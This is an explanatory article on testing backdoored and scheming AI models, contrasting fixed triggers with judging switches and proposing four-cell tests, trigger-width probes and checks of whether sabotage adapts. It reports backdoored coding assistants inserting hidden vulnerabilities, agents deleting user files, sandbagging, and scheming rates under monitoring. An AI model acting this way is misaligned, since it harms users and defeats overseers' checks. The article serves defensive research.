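# Fixed betrayal triggers combined with capable execution in AI systems

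## What a fixed switch with capable execution is

Some AI systems behave safely until a particular cue appears in their input, then act harmfully whether or not it is a good moment to do so. The usual example is a coding assistant that writes sound code for a company's programmers for months. When a set cue appears in a request, perhaps a date or an unusual phrase, it starts writing code that works but contains a security hole an attacker can exploit. It would do this even in front of a security auditor, or in a toy program that nobody will ever run. Yet the holes may be skillfully made, fitted to each new task and hard to spot. Because a system can combine a crude decision about when to do harm with skill in carrying it out, the two need separate tests.

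The assistant is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, including computer code. Developers often adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning is also one way to plant a backdoor, which pairs a harmful response with a trigger. The trigger is a feature of the input, such as a word, date, topic or format, that changes the model's behaviour. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) surveys earlier attacks and explains that a backdoored code model can perform normally on clean inputs and return vulnerable code when the trigger is present. Many early attacks used dead code, lines that a program contains but never runs, as the trigger. Attackers needed to poison only a small part of the training data to implant the backdoor.

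*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defending models against such attacks, describes a model much like the coding assistant. The researchers used short programming requests, each paired with a secure answer and an answer containing a known type of vulnerability. They trained the model to give the secure answer in a "2024" condition and the insecure answer in a "2025" condition. They also rewarded it for keeping its internal activity similar in the two cases, which made the backdoor harder to defend against. The year is a crude cue because it carries almost no information about who will check the code or what a break-in would be worth.

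Seen from outside, the coding assistant makes a treacherous turn, a change from cooperative to harmful behaviour by an AI system that had seemed safe. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough. Bostrom also describes other variants. An AI might accept its own termination because it expects the programmers to build a successor with a similar goal. It might malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers place more trust in the next system. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might become clever enough to see that it could do this better by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. In all of these variants, the AI works out what would serve its goal. The coding assistant instead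 turns when the cue provokes it, regardless of its strength.

The calculating kind of betrayal is usually called scheming, where a system behaves well under training or testing as a means to a goal its developers did not intend. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, has human annotators look for two conditions: the agent pursues a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power, and it deliberately hides what it is doing. A trigger is not evidence of either. The assistant's good behaviour before the cue may simply be what the model does when the cue is absent, rather than a means to a goal.

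### The conditional policy

A single formula covers all these cases. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a hidden backdoor as a conditional policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each output or action the system might produce. In slightly simplified notation:

$$
p(a \mid z) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{harmful}}(a \mid z) & \text{if } T(z) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid z) & \text{if } T(z) = 0 \end{cases}
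$$

Here *a* is the output or action and *z* is everything the system sees. Matsuoka divides *z* into the current conversation, the environment (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), the system's lasting memory, and the state of the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools and permissions. The function *T* returns 1 or 0. The switch is whatever part of the system computes *T*, turning recognition of a trigger into a change from normal to harmful behaviour.

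*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a paper on models that write the chip-design language Verilog, uses a narrower version, in which the output is malicious if the prompt contains the trigger and benign otherwise. This suits a trigger that is a word or phrase. Matsuoka's broader version also allows the trigger to be a combination of two or three ordinary technical terms, a sign that the system is in real use, a political or geographic context, the contents of an email, a particular set of permissions, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. It also allows the rule to be stored in different places. The coding assistant's rule is in the numerical parameters that training adjusts, but a poisoned memory file or a malicious plug-in can produce the same conditional behaviour without changing the underlying model.

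Someone planting a backdoor wants the system to succeed at the harm when *T* = 1 and to be ordinarily useful, with few accidental activations, when *T* = 0. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the system carries out the planted harmful response. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does so anyway. A low attack success rate is ambiguous, because the switch may not have fired or the system may have attempted the harm and failed.

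A trigger can also arise without anyone planting it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would wish for. Harmful or hostile answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. The format became a trigger because it resembled the setting in which the models had learned to write insecure code.

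### Fixed switches and capable execution

The conditional policy describes a schemer as well as it describes a backdoor. A schemer also follows a benign policy at some times and a harmful one at others, and for a schemer *T* = 1 when circumstances favour a betrayal. What separates the two is the information that *T* depends on. Let *t* record whether the trigger is present, *s* the stakes, *c* the chance that the harm would succeed and *r* the risk of discovery, all as the system's input presents them, since a system can respond only to what reaches it. A switch is fixed when, for all values of *s*, *c* and *r*,

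$$
P(T = 1 \mid t, s, c, r) = P(T = 1 \mid t).
$$

The equation means that, whether the trigger is present or absent, the probability that the switch fires doesn't change with the stakes, the prospects of success or the danger of getting caught. A fixed switch stays off during a perfect opportunity if the trigger is absent, and it fires in a hopeless situation if the trigger is present. The equation fails for a judging switch because the system responds to some of these circumstances.

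The definition uses probabilities because real switches rarely fire on every triggered input. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% when the user was bored on a road trip. A switch that fires on only one triggered input in twelve is still fixed if that proportion stays the same whatever is at stake. The fishing comparison changes the cue but not the stakes, so it shows that a switch exists but not that it is fixed.

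Holding the trigger constant also matters because a trigger can coincide with a good opportunity. A backdoor keyed to administrator permissions, for example, would fire exactly when the system could do the most damage. Whoever chose the trigger would have determined that timing, but an investigator reading the logs might conclude that the model had waited for its chance. The model would check only for the permissions, so the backdoor would still fire if they gave access to worthless data or if the model had been told that a security team was watching.

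Execution is everything the model does to carry out the harm after the switch fires. It is capable if it succeeds on tasks that nobody trained the model to sabotage and adapts when something gets in the way. Suppose the coding assistant was trained to insert only one kind of memory error in one programming language. After the trigger, a user asks for a login page in a different language, where that error cannot occur. A model with capable execution writes a password check that an attacker can get around. If an automated scanner rejects the flaw, the model writes one that the scanner misses. A model with fixed execution tries to reproduce the memory error where it makes no sense, or fails to do any harm.

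Capable sabotage introduces a vulnerability but leaves the requested function working. A model that becomes bad at programming after the trigger will also produce vulnerabilities, but some of its programs will crash, and someone will notice. In the Verilog case, for example, the worrying flaw is one that passes the checks on a chip's design and can still be exploited once the chip is made.

The person who plants the trigger does not have to supply this skill. A model that has learned to avoid a class of vulnerability has probably learned most of what it needs to create one, so the planter may only have to connect a cue to an ability the model already has from general training. How far this holds is an empirical question that the 2024 sleeper-agent study by Hubinger and colleagues helped to open up. Its experiment with the two years offers a modest hint. The researchers kept JavaScript out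 of the training and used it to test whether their defence had removed the backdoor. That test makes sense only if the insecure habit had carried over to a language in which the model had never practised it. Still, each task was a short snippet with one known type of flaw, and writing such a snippet in a new language takes far less skill than getting past a scanner.

### Four combinations

Because the switch and the execution can vary separately, there are four kinds of system to tell apart.

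| | Fixed execution | Capable execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed switch** | A logic bomb in ordinary software | The backdoored coding assistant |
| **Judging switch** | A model that chooses when to fail a test, and can do nothing else | A schemer |

A logic bomb is code that lies dormant in a program until some condition holds. The US Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, a press release from August 2025, describes a real one. Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, wrote code that would lock out every user if Lu's account in the company directory was no longer active. Lu named the code after its trigger, "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". In September 2019 the company put Lu on leave, and the code ran, affecting thousands of users around the world. An administrator who disabled the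 account by mistake would have set it off too. The lockout method was also fixed, so if the company had blocked it, the code could not have switched to another.

The coding assistant also has a fixed trigger, but it responds with the abilities of a general-purpose model instead of a fixed action. Lu had to decide in advance exactly what the code would do, whereas someone who backdoors a capable model can leave the action unspecified. The form of the harm then depends on what the task allows.

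Deliberate underperformance on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, can combine a judging switch with fixed execution. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention an agent that does badly on an evaluation because it reasons that a poor result will make its deployment more likely. If this agent can only deceive by giving wrong answers, its execution is fixed, though its choice of moment may be subtle because it has to recognise the test and predict what the evaluators will do with the score. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, would count this as scheming, which it defines as misalignment combined with covertness. The agent has a schemer's motive, but the schemer in the last cell of the table can both choose its moment and pursue its goal by whatever means are available.

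A fixed switch fires whenever its cue appears, even under observation, so a tester who happens on the cue will see the harm at once. But staging a tempting opportunity, such as leaving passwords in view and turning off the monitoring, will not trigger the switch if the cue is missing. A schemer might take that opportunity, or might recognise the test and behave well. A clean result on a test suited to one kind of system is therefore weak evidence about the other kind.

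### Levels of deception

Biologists had to distinguish kinds of deception well before AI researchers did, since many animals mislead others but few can plausibly have a plan. In 1986 the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell proposed four levels of deception, which *Everybody Lies* (Šekrst, 2022) describes in detail. At the first level, an animal deceives because it cannot do otherwise, like a harmless butterfly that looks like a foul-tasting one. At the second, another organism triggers the behaviour, and the animal is "programmed to do *p* given that *q* is the case". This rule has the same form as a fixed switch, with *q* as the trigger. At the third, an animal repeats deceptive behaviour that has worked before, like a dog that limps because limping once got it more petting. At the fourth, the deceiver takes account of what its target believes and adjusts as the target reacts.

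Smith and colleagues adapt this scheme to AI and reduce it to three levels. Passive deception is a standing property, such as a stick insect's body, which misleads predators without the insect doing anything. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue, and their standard example is an opossum that plays dead when it feels threatened. This level combines Mitchell's inborn and learned responses, because the distinction between evolved and individually learned behaviour has no obvious counterpart in a model that acquired all its behaviour in training. Strategic deception, which they also call complex or tactical, means misleading someone because of the effect the false belief will have. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold, and would play differently against an opponent who seemed certain to call.

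Smith and colleagues' AI example of conditioned deception is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. They think this model is probably producing a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. They illustrate a test for such cases with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, that suggests a habit. The definition of a fixed switch relies on the same reasoning, since it depends on whether the behaviour changes when something a strategist would care about changes.

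Mice show both fixed and flexible behaviour. Nearly all laboratory mice freeze in the same way at the smell of a predator, even when no predator is there and neither they nor their ancestors in the breeding line ever met one. In *Catch me if you can*, d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024) filmed wild black-striped mice near Warsaw. In 21 of 143 encounters, a mouse in a box with one exit hid beside the opening as another mouse came in, then slipped out, often once the newcomer's back was turned. How long it waited varied with what the other mouse did. d'Isa and colleagues think this suggests intentional deception, though they cannot rule out that the mice had learned part of the manoeuvre in their burrows.

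These levels grade a whole behaviour at once, which is a problem for the coding assistant because its behaviour may combine levels. In the opossum, the cue and the act are both stereotyped, so it is the animal counterpart of a logic bomb. The assistant's switch is conditioned, but once it has fired, the model might add a reassuring comment above the flawed line. If it does this to make a reviewer believe someone has already checked the line, that part of the act is strategic deception, even though the act began as a reflex. Asking whether "the model" is deceptive fails to distinguish the switch from what the model does after it fires. It is also difficult to show that any given act of deception is strategic.

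Even if the decision to betray is as automatic as an opossum's collapse, a catastrophe may still involve intentional planning. A person may do the planning, as Lu did by choosing both the condition and the damage in advance. Planning may also occur only during execution, since a long attack with many steps may require a plan even if no plan led to its start. Or there may be no planning at all. The Python format became a trigger without anyone choosing it, and Matsuoka's analysis of compound failures in AI agents does not require the model to have intentions. If a catastrophe can happen without any planning, proving that a model does not scheme would not reduce that danger.

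## Testing whether the switch is fixed

A fixed switch does not depend on the stakes, the chance of success or the risk of discovery, so a tester can look for one by changing these factors and counting how often the harmful behaviour appears. The tester first varies whether the system could do any harm while keeping the trigger constant, then varies the trigger while keeping the opportunity constant. Together these give four groups of runs, or cells: trigger present or absent, with harm possible or impossible.

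### The four-cell test

Suppose a tester suspects that a coding assistant inserts security holes whenever a request mentions a product called Larkspur. The tester writes 200 programming tasks, such as login pages and file uploads, and prepares four versions of each. In two versions, the accompanying files show that the code will run on a live site that takes customers' payments. In the other two, they show that the code is for a classroom exercise on an offline computer that the teacher will wipe after the lesson. One version in each pair mentions Larkspur, and the other mentions a different product.

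The tester counts every attempt, including a security hole in the classroom exercise that nobody could exploit. Counting only successful attacks would leave the "harm impossible" cells empty and make every switch appear to depend on whether harm is possible. Clumsy attempts also count, because this stage tests when the switch fires, not how well the model carries out the harm.

These invented results show what three different systems might do:

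| | Trigger, harm possible | Trigger, harm impossible | No trigger, harm possible | No trigger, harm impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed switch** | 98% | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| **Judging switch, indifferent to the trigger** | 70% | 3% | 69% | 3% |
| **Judging switch that also needs the trigger** | 70% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

When the product name is present, the fixed switch fires at nearly the same rate whether or not the flaw could hurt anyone. It almost never fires without the name, and the remaining 1% could be ordinary programming mistakes. A schemer that ignores the name inserts the flaw when it could do harm, whether or not the name is present. A switch that needs both the name and an opportunity to do harm is not fixed, but a tester who ran only the two "harm possible" cells would mistake it for a fixed one.

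The fixed switch's rates differ by one percentage point, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two proportions, with 200 runs in each cell, is

$$
(0.98 - 0.97) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{200} + \frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{200}} = 0.01 \pm 0.031.
$$

The margin is about 3 points either way, so the true difference probably lies between −2 and +4 points. For the judging switch, the same formula gives 67 points, plus or minus 7. The fixed switch's result makes it unlikely that opportunity has an effect much larger than 4 points, but does not prove that it has none. The tester should decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

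The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester had run only 20 tasks ten times each, runs on the same task would tend to agree, and the formula would understate the uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.2 between those runs, the margin would grow from 3 points to about 5. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) note the same problem in *Inoculation Adapters*, where some intervals treat 480 answers as independent although they come from only 48 questions.

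Testing a weak switch takes far more runs. If a model misbehaves 8.7% of the time when its cue appears, as GPT-4o did when a user was bored on a fishing trip, the tester would need nearly 700 runs per cell for a 3-point margin. With 200 runs per cell, the rate could fall by half when harm became impossible, and the tester might not be able to tell the drop from chance.

The payment site and the classroom exercise differ in several ways, and the effects of those differences could cancel out. For example, a system drawn to high stakes but deterred by close scrutiny might attack both equally often, so further rounds should change one thing at a time. The most informative change is to make causing harm backfire on the system, such as by telling it that a scanner will reject any flawed code and alert the security team, because a system with a fixed switch would write the flawed code anyway.

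*SchemeArena* varies factors separately in this way across 400 scenarios for AI agents, including or leaving out a long-term goal, pressure, hints about how to scheme, and monitoring. When agents had a goal and a light hint, telling them they were being monitored raised the scheming rate from 77.0% to 81.9% for OpenAI's o4-mini, from 70.9% to 76.5% for o1, and from 63.1% to 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With about 400 scenarios per condition, the margin of error on each difference is roughly 6 points if the samples are independent. Any one of these increases could be chance, though all three models changed in the same direction. The models are also several generations old, so the study's design is more useful than its rates.

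Two Qwen3 models in the same study schemed in about 99% of runs with a light hint, and monitoring made almost no difference. This could mean the switch is fixed, or the hint may have pushed the models so hard that a modest deterrent had no visible effect. Without a goal, pressure or hints, scheming rates across the tested models were 22% to 32%. A tester who sees rates near 100% in both opportunity cells can weaken the trigger, perhaps by misspelling it, until it works about half the time, and then vary the opportunity again.

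Very low rates cause the opposite problem. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues varied the stakes, the oversight and the agent's influence over the outcome in four realistic settings. According to Elstner's summary, scheming was near zero without special encouragement, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 3% in one setting. At that rate, 200 runs of one condition would produce about six cases, too few to show what the system responds to. *SchemeArena* kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed, which probably helps explain its much higher baseline.

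### How wide the trigger is

The four-cell test needs a candidate trigger, and a tester may not have one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly unless a certain phrase comes first. It then agrees with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. The model's ordinary behaviour gives no clue to the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. But many triggers are broader than the phrase someone planted, so a close guess may be enough. This breadth also makes the "trigger absent" cells misleading if they contain something the model treats as the trigger.

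Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured width directly. LoRA adapters are small sets of additional weights that people download to adapt an existing model to a task. In Lelle's experiments, the task was to label a prompt as benign or as a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to take over a model's instructions. The backdoor made the classifier call an attack benign when the prompt began with a citation to one section of an RFC, a numbered document of the kind that defines internet standards. Lelle then put 42 candidate prefixes, in 10 categories, in front of the attacks. For the most heavily poisoned adapter, a version of the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the results were:

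| Prefix | Attacks labelled benign |
|---|---|
| The planted RFC citation | 100% |
| The same citation with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Other technical standards without a section number | 18% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
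| Legal and regulatory citations | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |
| Claims of authority | 1% |

"RFC" and a number accounted for almost all of the trigger's effect, although Lelle had expected the model to learn a more general pattern, a technical authority followed by a numbered section. The trigger had no sharp boundary, since other technical standards still activated the backdoor about 17% of the time, compared with 3% for random phrases. The trigger also widened as the backdoor grew stronger. In a weakly poisoned adapter, the planted citation worked 25% of the time and new RFC citations 16%.

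The same attack on Llama 3.2 1B produced a different trigger: prefixes beginning with the lowercase word "per", the first word of the planted citation. These prefixes worked 90% of the time, compared with 5% for others, and even a meaningless control phrase worked if it began with "per". When Lelle planted a longer trigger made of common English words in the Qwen model, the model learned the combination, and none of the other categories set it off. How broad a trigger is therefore depends on both the phrase and the model, and even the person who plants it may not know what the model has learned.

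Lelle also turned the list of prefixes into a detector. If $r_p$ is the attack success rate with prefix $p$, and there are $m$ prefixes, the detector uses the average rate and the gap between the highest rate and the average:

$$
\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p.
$$

A narrow trigger produces a large gap because one prefix stands out, while a wide trigger also raises the average. Lelle tried the detector on 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones. When the list left out the planted citation but included other RFC citations, both measures separated the two groups perfectly. When it contained no RFC citations, the gap caught 25 of the 30 and the average caught 26, at thresholds that flagged none of the clean adapters. Four clean adapters are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, but the comparison shows that the detector works better when the list includes citations similar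 to the trigger. The harm in these experiments was a single wrong label, so the experiments provide evidence about switches but almost none about execution.

A planted trigger can also be so wide that it hardly works as a trigger. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice, always with a fixed trigger at the start of the conversation. They then asked general questions outside finance, both with the trigger and with five other opening prompts. They measure narrowness as

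$$
\Delta = B(\text{trigger}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s),
$$

where $B$ is the rate of misaligned answers and $S$ is the set of other prompts. With a random code string as the trigger, the rate was 60.7% when the string was present and 49.3% when it was absent, so the string accounted for only 11 points. A string of digits accounted for 8, a future date for 21, and an unusual persona for 39. When Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty for changing the model's default behaviour, the rates without the trigger fell to between 2% and 5%.

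A tester who had measured only triggered inputs would have concluded that all four triggers worked well. The "trigger absent" cells need several contexts, because a single unrepresentative context can make a model look safer than it is or a trigger look wider than it is.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Fine-tuning can also create an unintended trigger, as it did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with poisoned fish recipes and insecure code. Their full results show how strong such triggers can be and how often the triggered behavior appears without the trigger.

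In the recipe experiment, the researchers asked eight questions unrelated to recipes, each in a plain version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. They collected 100 answers to each version. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner. It gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions of these two questions. The trained model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, matched that of the original GPT-4o.

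GPT-4.1's bad behaviour was less closely tied to the cue. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to questions without the cue for any mixture, but its appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving some even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned. As that share rose, the bad behaviour spread further beyond the cue. A tester should expect a model with this kind of trigger to sometimes misbehave when the cue is absent.

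The insecure-code experiments used a stronger cue, the instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The rates below are averages over the test questions, except for the recipes, where they cover three of them:

| Training | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
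| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | 0% to 0.1% | 0.41% |

Other cues worked besides the Python string. Putting the question inside a template for a web application raised the rate, and so did a note saying that the user was a professional Python programmer, though less strongly. Not every question followed the average. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. A tester who relied on that question alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the training data affected the model.

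The evidence about later benign training is thinner. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. With the Python cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, or about 10 in 2,400. The paper gives the rate without the cue variously as "near-zero", 0.1% and 0%, so the ratio between the two is uncertain. The benign training removed most of the behaviour even with the cue present, but at a rate of 0.41%, a tester who did 200 runs with the cue would have about a 44% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a larger effect from earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which safety training on chat removed misaligned behaviour from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

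An attempt to prevent misalignment can create a trigger. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable, then remove the instruction before anyone uses the model, hoping the behaviour will disappear with it. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned to identify as Hitler when a prompt contained a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts with that formatting. Inoculation usually brought this close to zero, but the rate was nearly 100% when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Some models also gave the name when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

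Riché and colleagues found the same kind of leakage in two Qwen models. After inoculation, they could bring back the unwanted behaviour with prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. This suggests that a tester with access to the training data can look for triggers by starting with the prompts and formats in it, then trying their opposites and harmless sentences that resemble them.

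Even that may not be enough, because a model can infer a trigger that appears nowhere in its training examples. Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported such an inductive backdoor in December 2025. They fine-tuned a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the later films. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, in which the Terminator is a killer, it adopted the opposite goals, although no training example had paired 1984 with those goals. The model had learned to act as the Terminator, and it drew both the trigger and the response from its general knowledge.

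A search of the fine-tuning data for suspicious examples would find nothing harmful. It would be better to consider which character or story the data brings to mind and when that character behaves differently. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that internal features common to several kinds of planted backdoor did not capture inductive backdoors, so a detector developed on planted triggers may miss the inductive kind.

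All of these experiments, like the fishing comparison, varied the cue but not the stakes. To find out whether the switches are fixed, a tester would have to try a cue such as the Python string in all four cells.

### Ways to misread the results

A trigger based on meaning rather than particular words can look like judgement. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who became rude and in none with a user who stayed polite. In one conversation, it gave sensible advice about a circuit breaker until the user was rude, then recommended bypassing the breaker. The model may have been retaliating, or the insult may have been a fixed cue. To find out which, a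 tester could keep the insult and vary the consequences of bad advice, for example by having the user mention that an electrician has already replaced the breaker. If the switch is fixed, the rate of harmful advice should stay the same.

The same mistake can affect the four-cell test. Suppose the trigger is the whole topic of live websites, not the name Larkspur. The payment-site files would contain the trigger and the classroom files would not, so the results would look like those of a schemer. The tester can expose the error by separating the topic from the facts. One set of files could discuss live servers and customer payments but make clear that the site closed years ago. Another could describe a real opportunity without any of the usual vocabulary. A semantic trigger would fire on the first set but not the second, and a judging switch would do the reverse. A trigger that responded to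 real opportunities however they were described would be a judging switch by definition.

Some of the harmful answers may have nothing to do with the switch. *Story Imprinting* repeated the insult experiment with another model, Kimi K2.6, which sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even without fine-tuning. It apparently treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice and reversed itself to please the user. Running an unmodified model through the same four cells shows how much of the behaviour was present before fine-tuning.

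A trigger that often coincides with opportunity, like the administrator permissions in the earlier example, can make an assistant seem to choose when to attack. Suppose that an assistant had those permissions in 50 logged sessions, and that 48 of them also gave it access to valuable data. The backdoor would fire in all 50, and an investigator could easily dismiss the two attacks on worthless data as mistakes. Collecting more logs would help only slowly, but a tester can create as many sessions as necessary in which the assistant has only the permissions or only access to valuable data. If it attacks worthless data whenever it has the permissions, and leaves valuable data alone when it can reach it without them, the good timing came from the trigger. That timing can still make the attacks more damaging.

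Changing the scenario may also change what the model believes or what role it is playing. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed the model's beliefs about itself. Other prompts seemed to produce fiction. When one cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a breach to hide from the president, the model answered in the style of a novel, describing its posture and expression. With prompts of this kind, which come from an honesty test called MASK, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity.

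In a four-cell test, role-play could be mistaken for judgement. A dramatic description of a vulnerable payment site might invite the model to play a villain, so the harm would increase with the apparent opportunity even though the model was only following the genre. If so, the rate of harm should change when the tester presents the same facts in a drier style, and an unmodified model may misbehave too. To check how realistic prompts seemed, Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to see them in real use, and compared the answers with those for prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts. A tester could compare the four cells in the same way and rewrite any that seem much less plausible than the others. The question belongs in a separate conversation, because it draws the model's attention to signs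 of a test that it might not otherwise have considered.

Disbelief can also make a switch look fixed when it isn't. A judging model might doubt that the classroom computer is really offline and attack in both opportunity cells. To check for this, the tester can show the model that harm is impossible instead of just saying so. The model could try to reach the network and fail, or look for the payment site and find that it no longer exists. If the attacks then become less frequent with the trigger still in place, the switch is not fixed.

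## Testing whether the execution is capable

The four-cell test counts every attempt at harm, however clumsy, because it measures when the switch fires. A test of the execution counts successes among the runs in which the switch did fire. On triggered inputs, the two are related by

$$
P(\text{harm succeeds}) = P(\text{switch fires}) \times P(\text{harm succeeds} \mid \text{switch fires}).
$$

The left side is the attack success rate, and only the last term describes the execution. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured both attempts and successes in coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. They backdoored two small Qwen models so that a trigger in the agent's surroundings made it issue a harmful command, such as one that deletes the user's work. In one condition, a model attempted the command in 41.3% of triggered runs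 and succeeded in 32.7%, so about four in five attempts worked. In the other eleven conditions, every attempt succeeded, so the attack success rate depended only on how often the model attempted the command.

Success also needs a definition. For the coding assistant that reacts to the name Larkspur, it could mean that the program does what the user asked, contains a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and passes the review it would face in practice. The tester can then make three checks on the triggered runs:

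1. Does the harm succeed on tasks unlike those used to install the switch?
2. Does the model adapt when something blocks its first route?
3. Does the harm come close to what the same model can do when someone openly asks for it?

### Unfamiliar tasks

If someone installed the Larkspur switch using examples of login pages written in Python, the tester could ask for file storage in a phone app, a currency calculation or the settings for a cloud server. A tester who doesn't know the training examples can try many kinds of task and check whether the harm succeeds in only a few.

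The scoring matters as much as the choice of tasks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* tested its year-triggered model on JavaScript by having another model compare each answer with a secure and an insecure reference and check it for one named vulnerability. This is enough to tell whether a defence has removed the backdoor, but it does not show that the program worked, or that the model could have chosen a different flaw for a task where the named one made no sense. A stricter test would run each program and try to break into it.

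A high success rate on new tasks can also be misleading. Syros and colleagues' models carried out the harmful command in 86% to 100% of triggered runs on tasks like those in training. In five unfamiliar software projects, the rate was 33% to 63% for lightly poisoned models and 84% to 95% for heavily poisoned ones. The trigger still worked in new projects, but the models didn't have to adapt the harmful act, because they had memorised a command that deletes a folder in any project. A test of skill needs new tasks that require a different harmful act.

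The same agents remained good at ordinary work. After the full training procedure, the smaller one scored 35.6% on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software, it scored 40.9%, compared with 42.9% for the clean model. An agent can therefore be a competent programmer while its harmful behaviour is a single memorised line, so a general coding benchmark cannot replace a test of the execution. A system with fixed execution can still be dangerous, because one line is enough to destroy a user's files.

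### Blocked routes

To test whether the model adapts, the tester lets the trigger fire and then makes the first attempt at sabotage fail. For example, a scanner could reject the Larkspur assistant's code and identify the faulty line. A model with capable execution would then hide a less obvious flaw elsewhere instead of resubmitting the same flaw or repairing the code.

An honest programmer may also introduce a new flaw by accident when rewriting rejected code, so the tester should send the same rejection when the trigger is absent. If 45% of the triggered rewrites contain a new exploitable flaw and 5% of the others do, accidents are unlikely to explain the difference. A model that learned three kinds of flaw in training could still respond to two rejections by switching to another kind each time, so the tester should keep rejecting the flaws it tries until it would have run out of learned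 ones. The trigger should stay present throughout, because otherwise the harm might stop only because the trigger is gone.

Syros and colleagues' agents met an obstacle of this kind when the researchers changed the software that connects the model to the computer. The training examples came from Anthropic's Claude Code. The results for the heavily poisoned models were:

| Agent software | Smaller model | Larger model |
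|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, used in training | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

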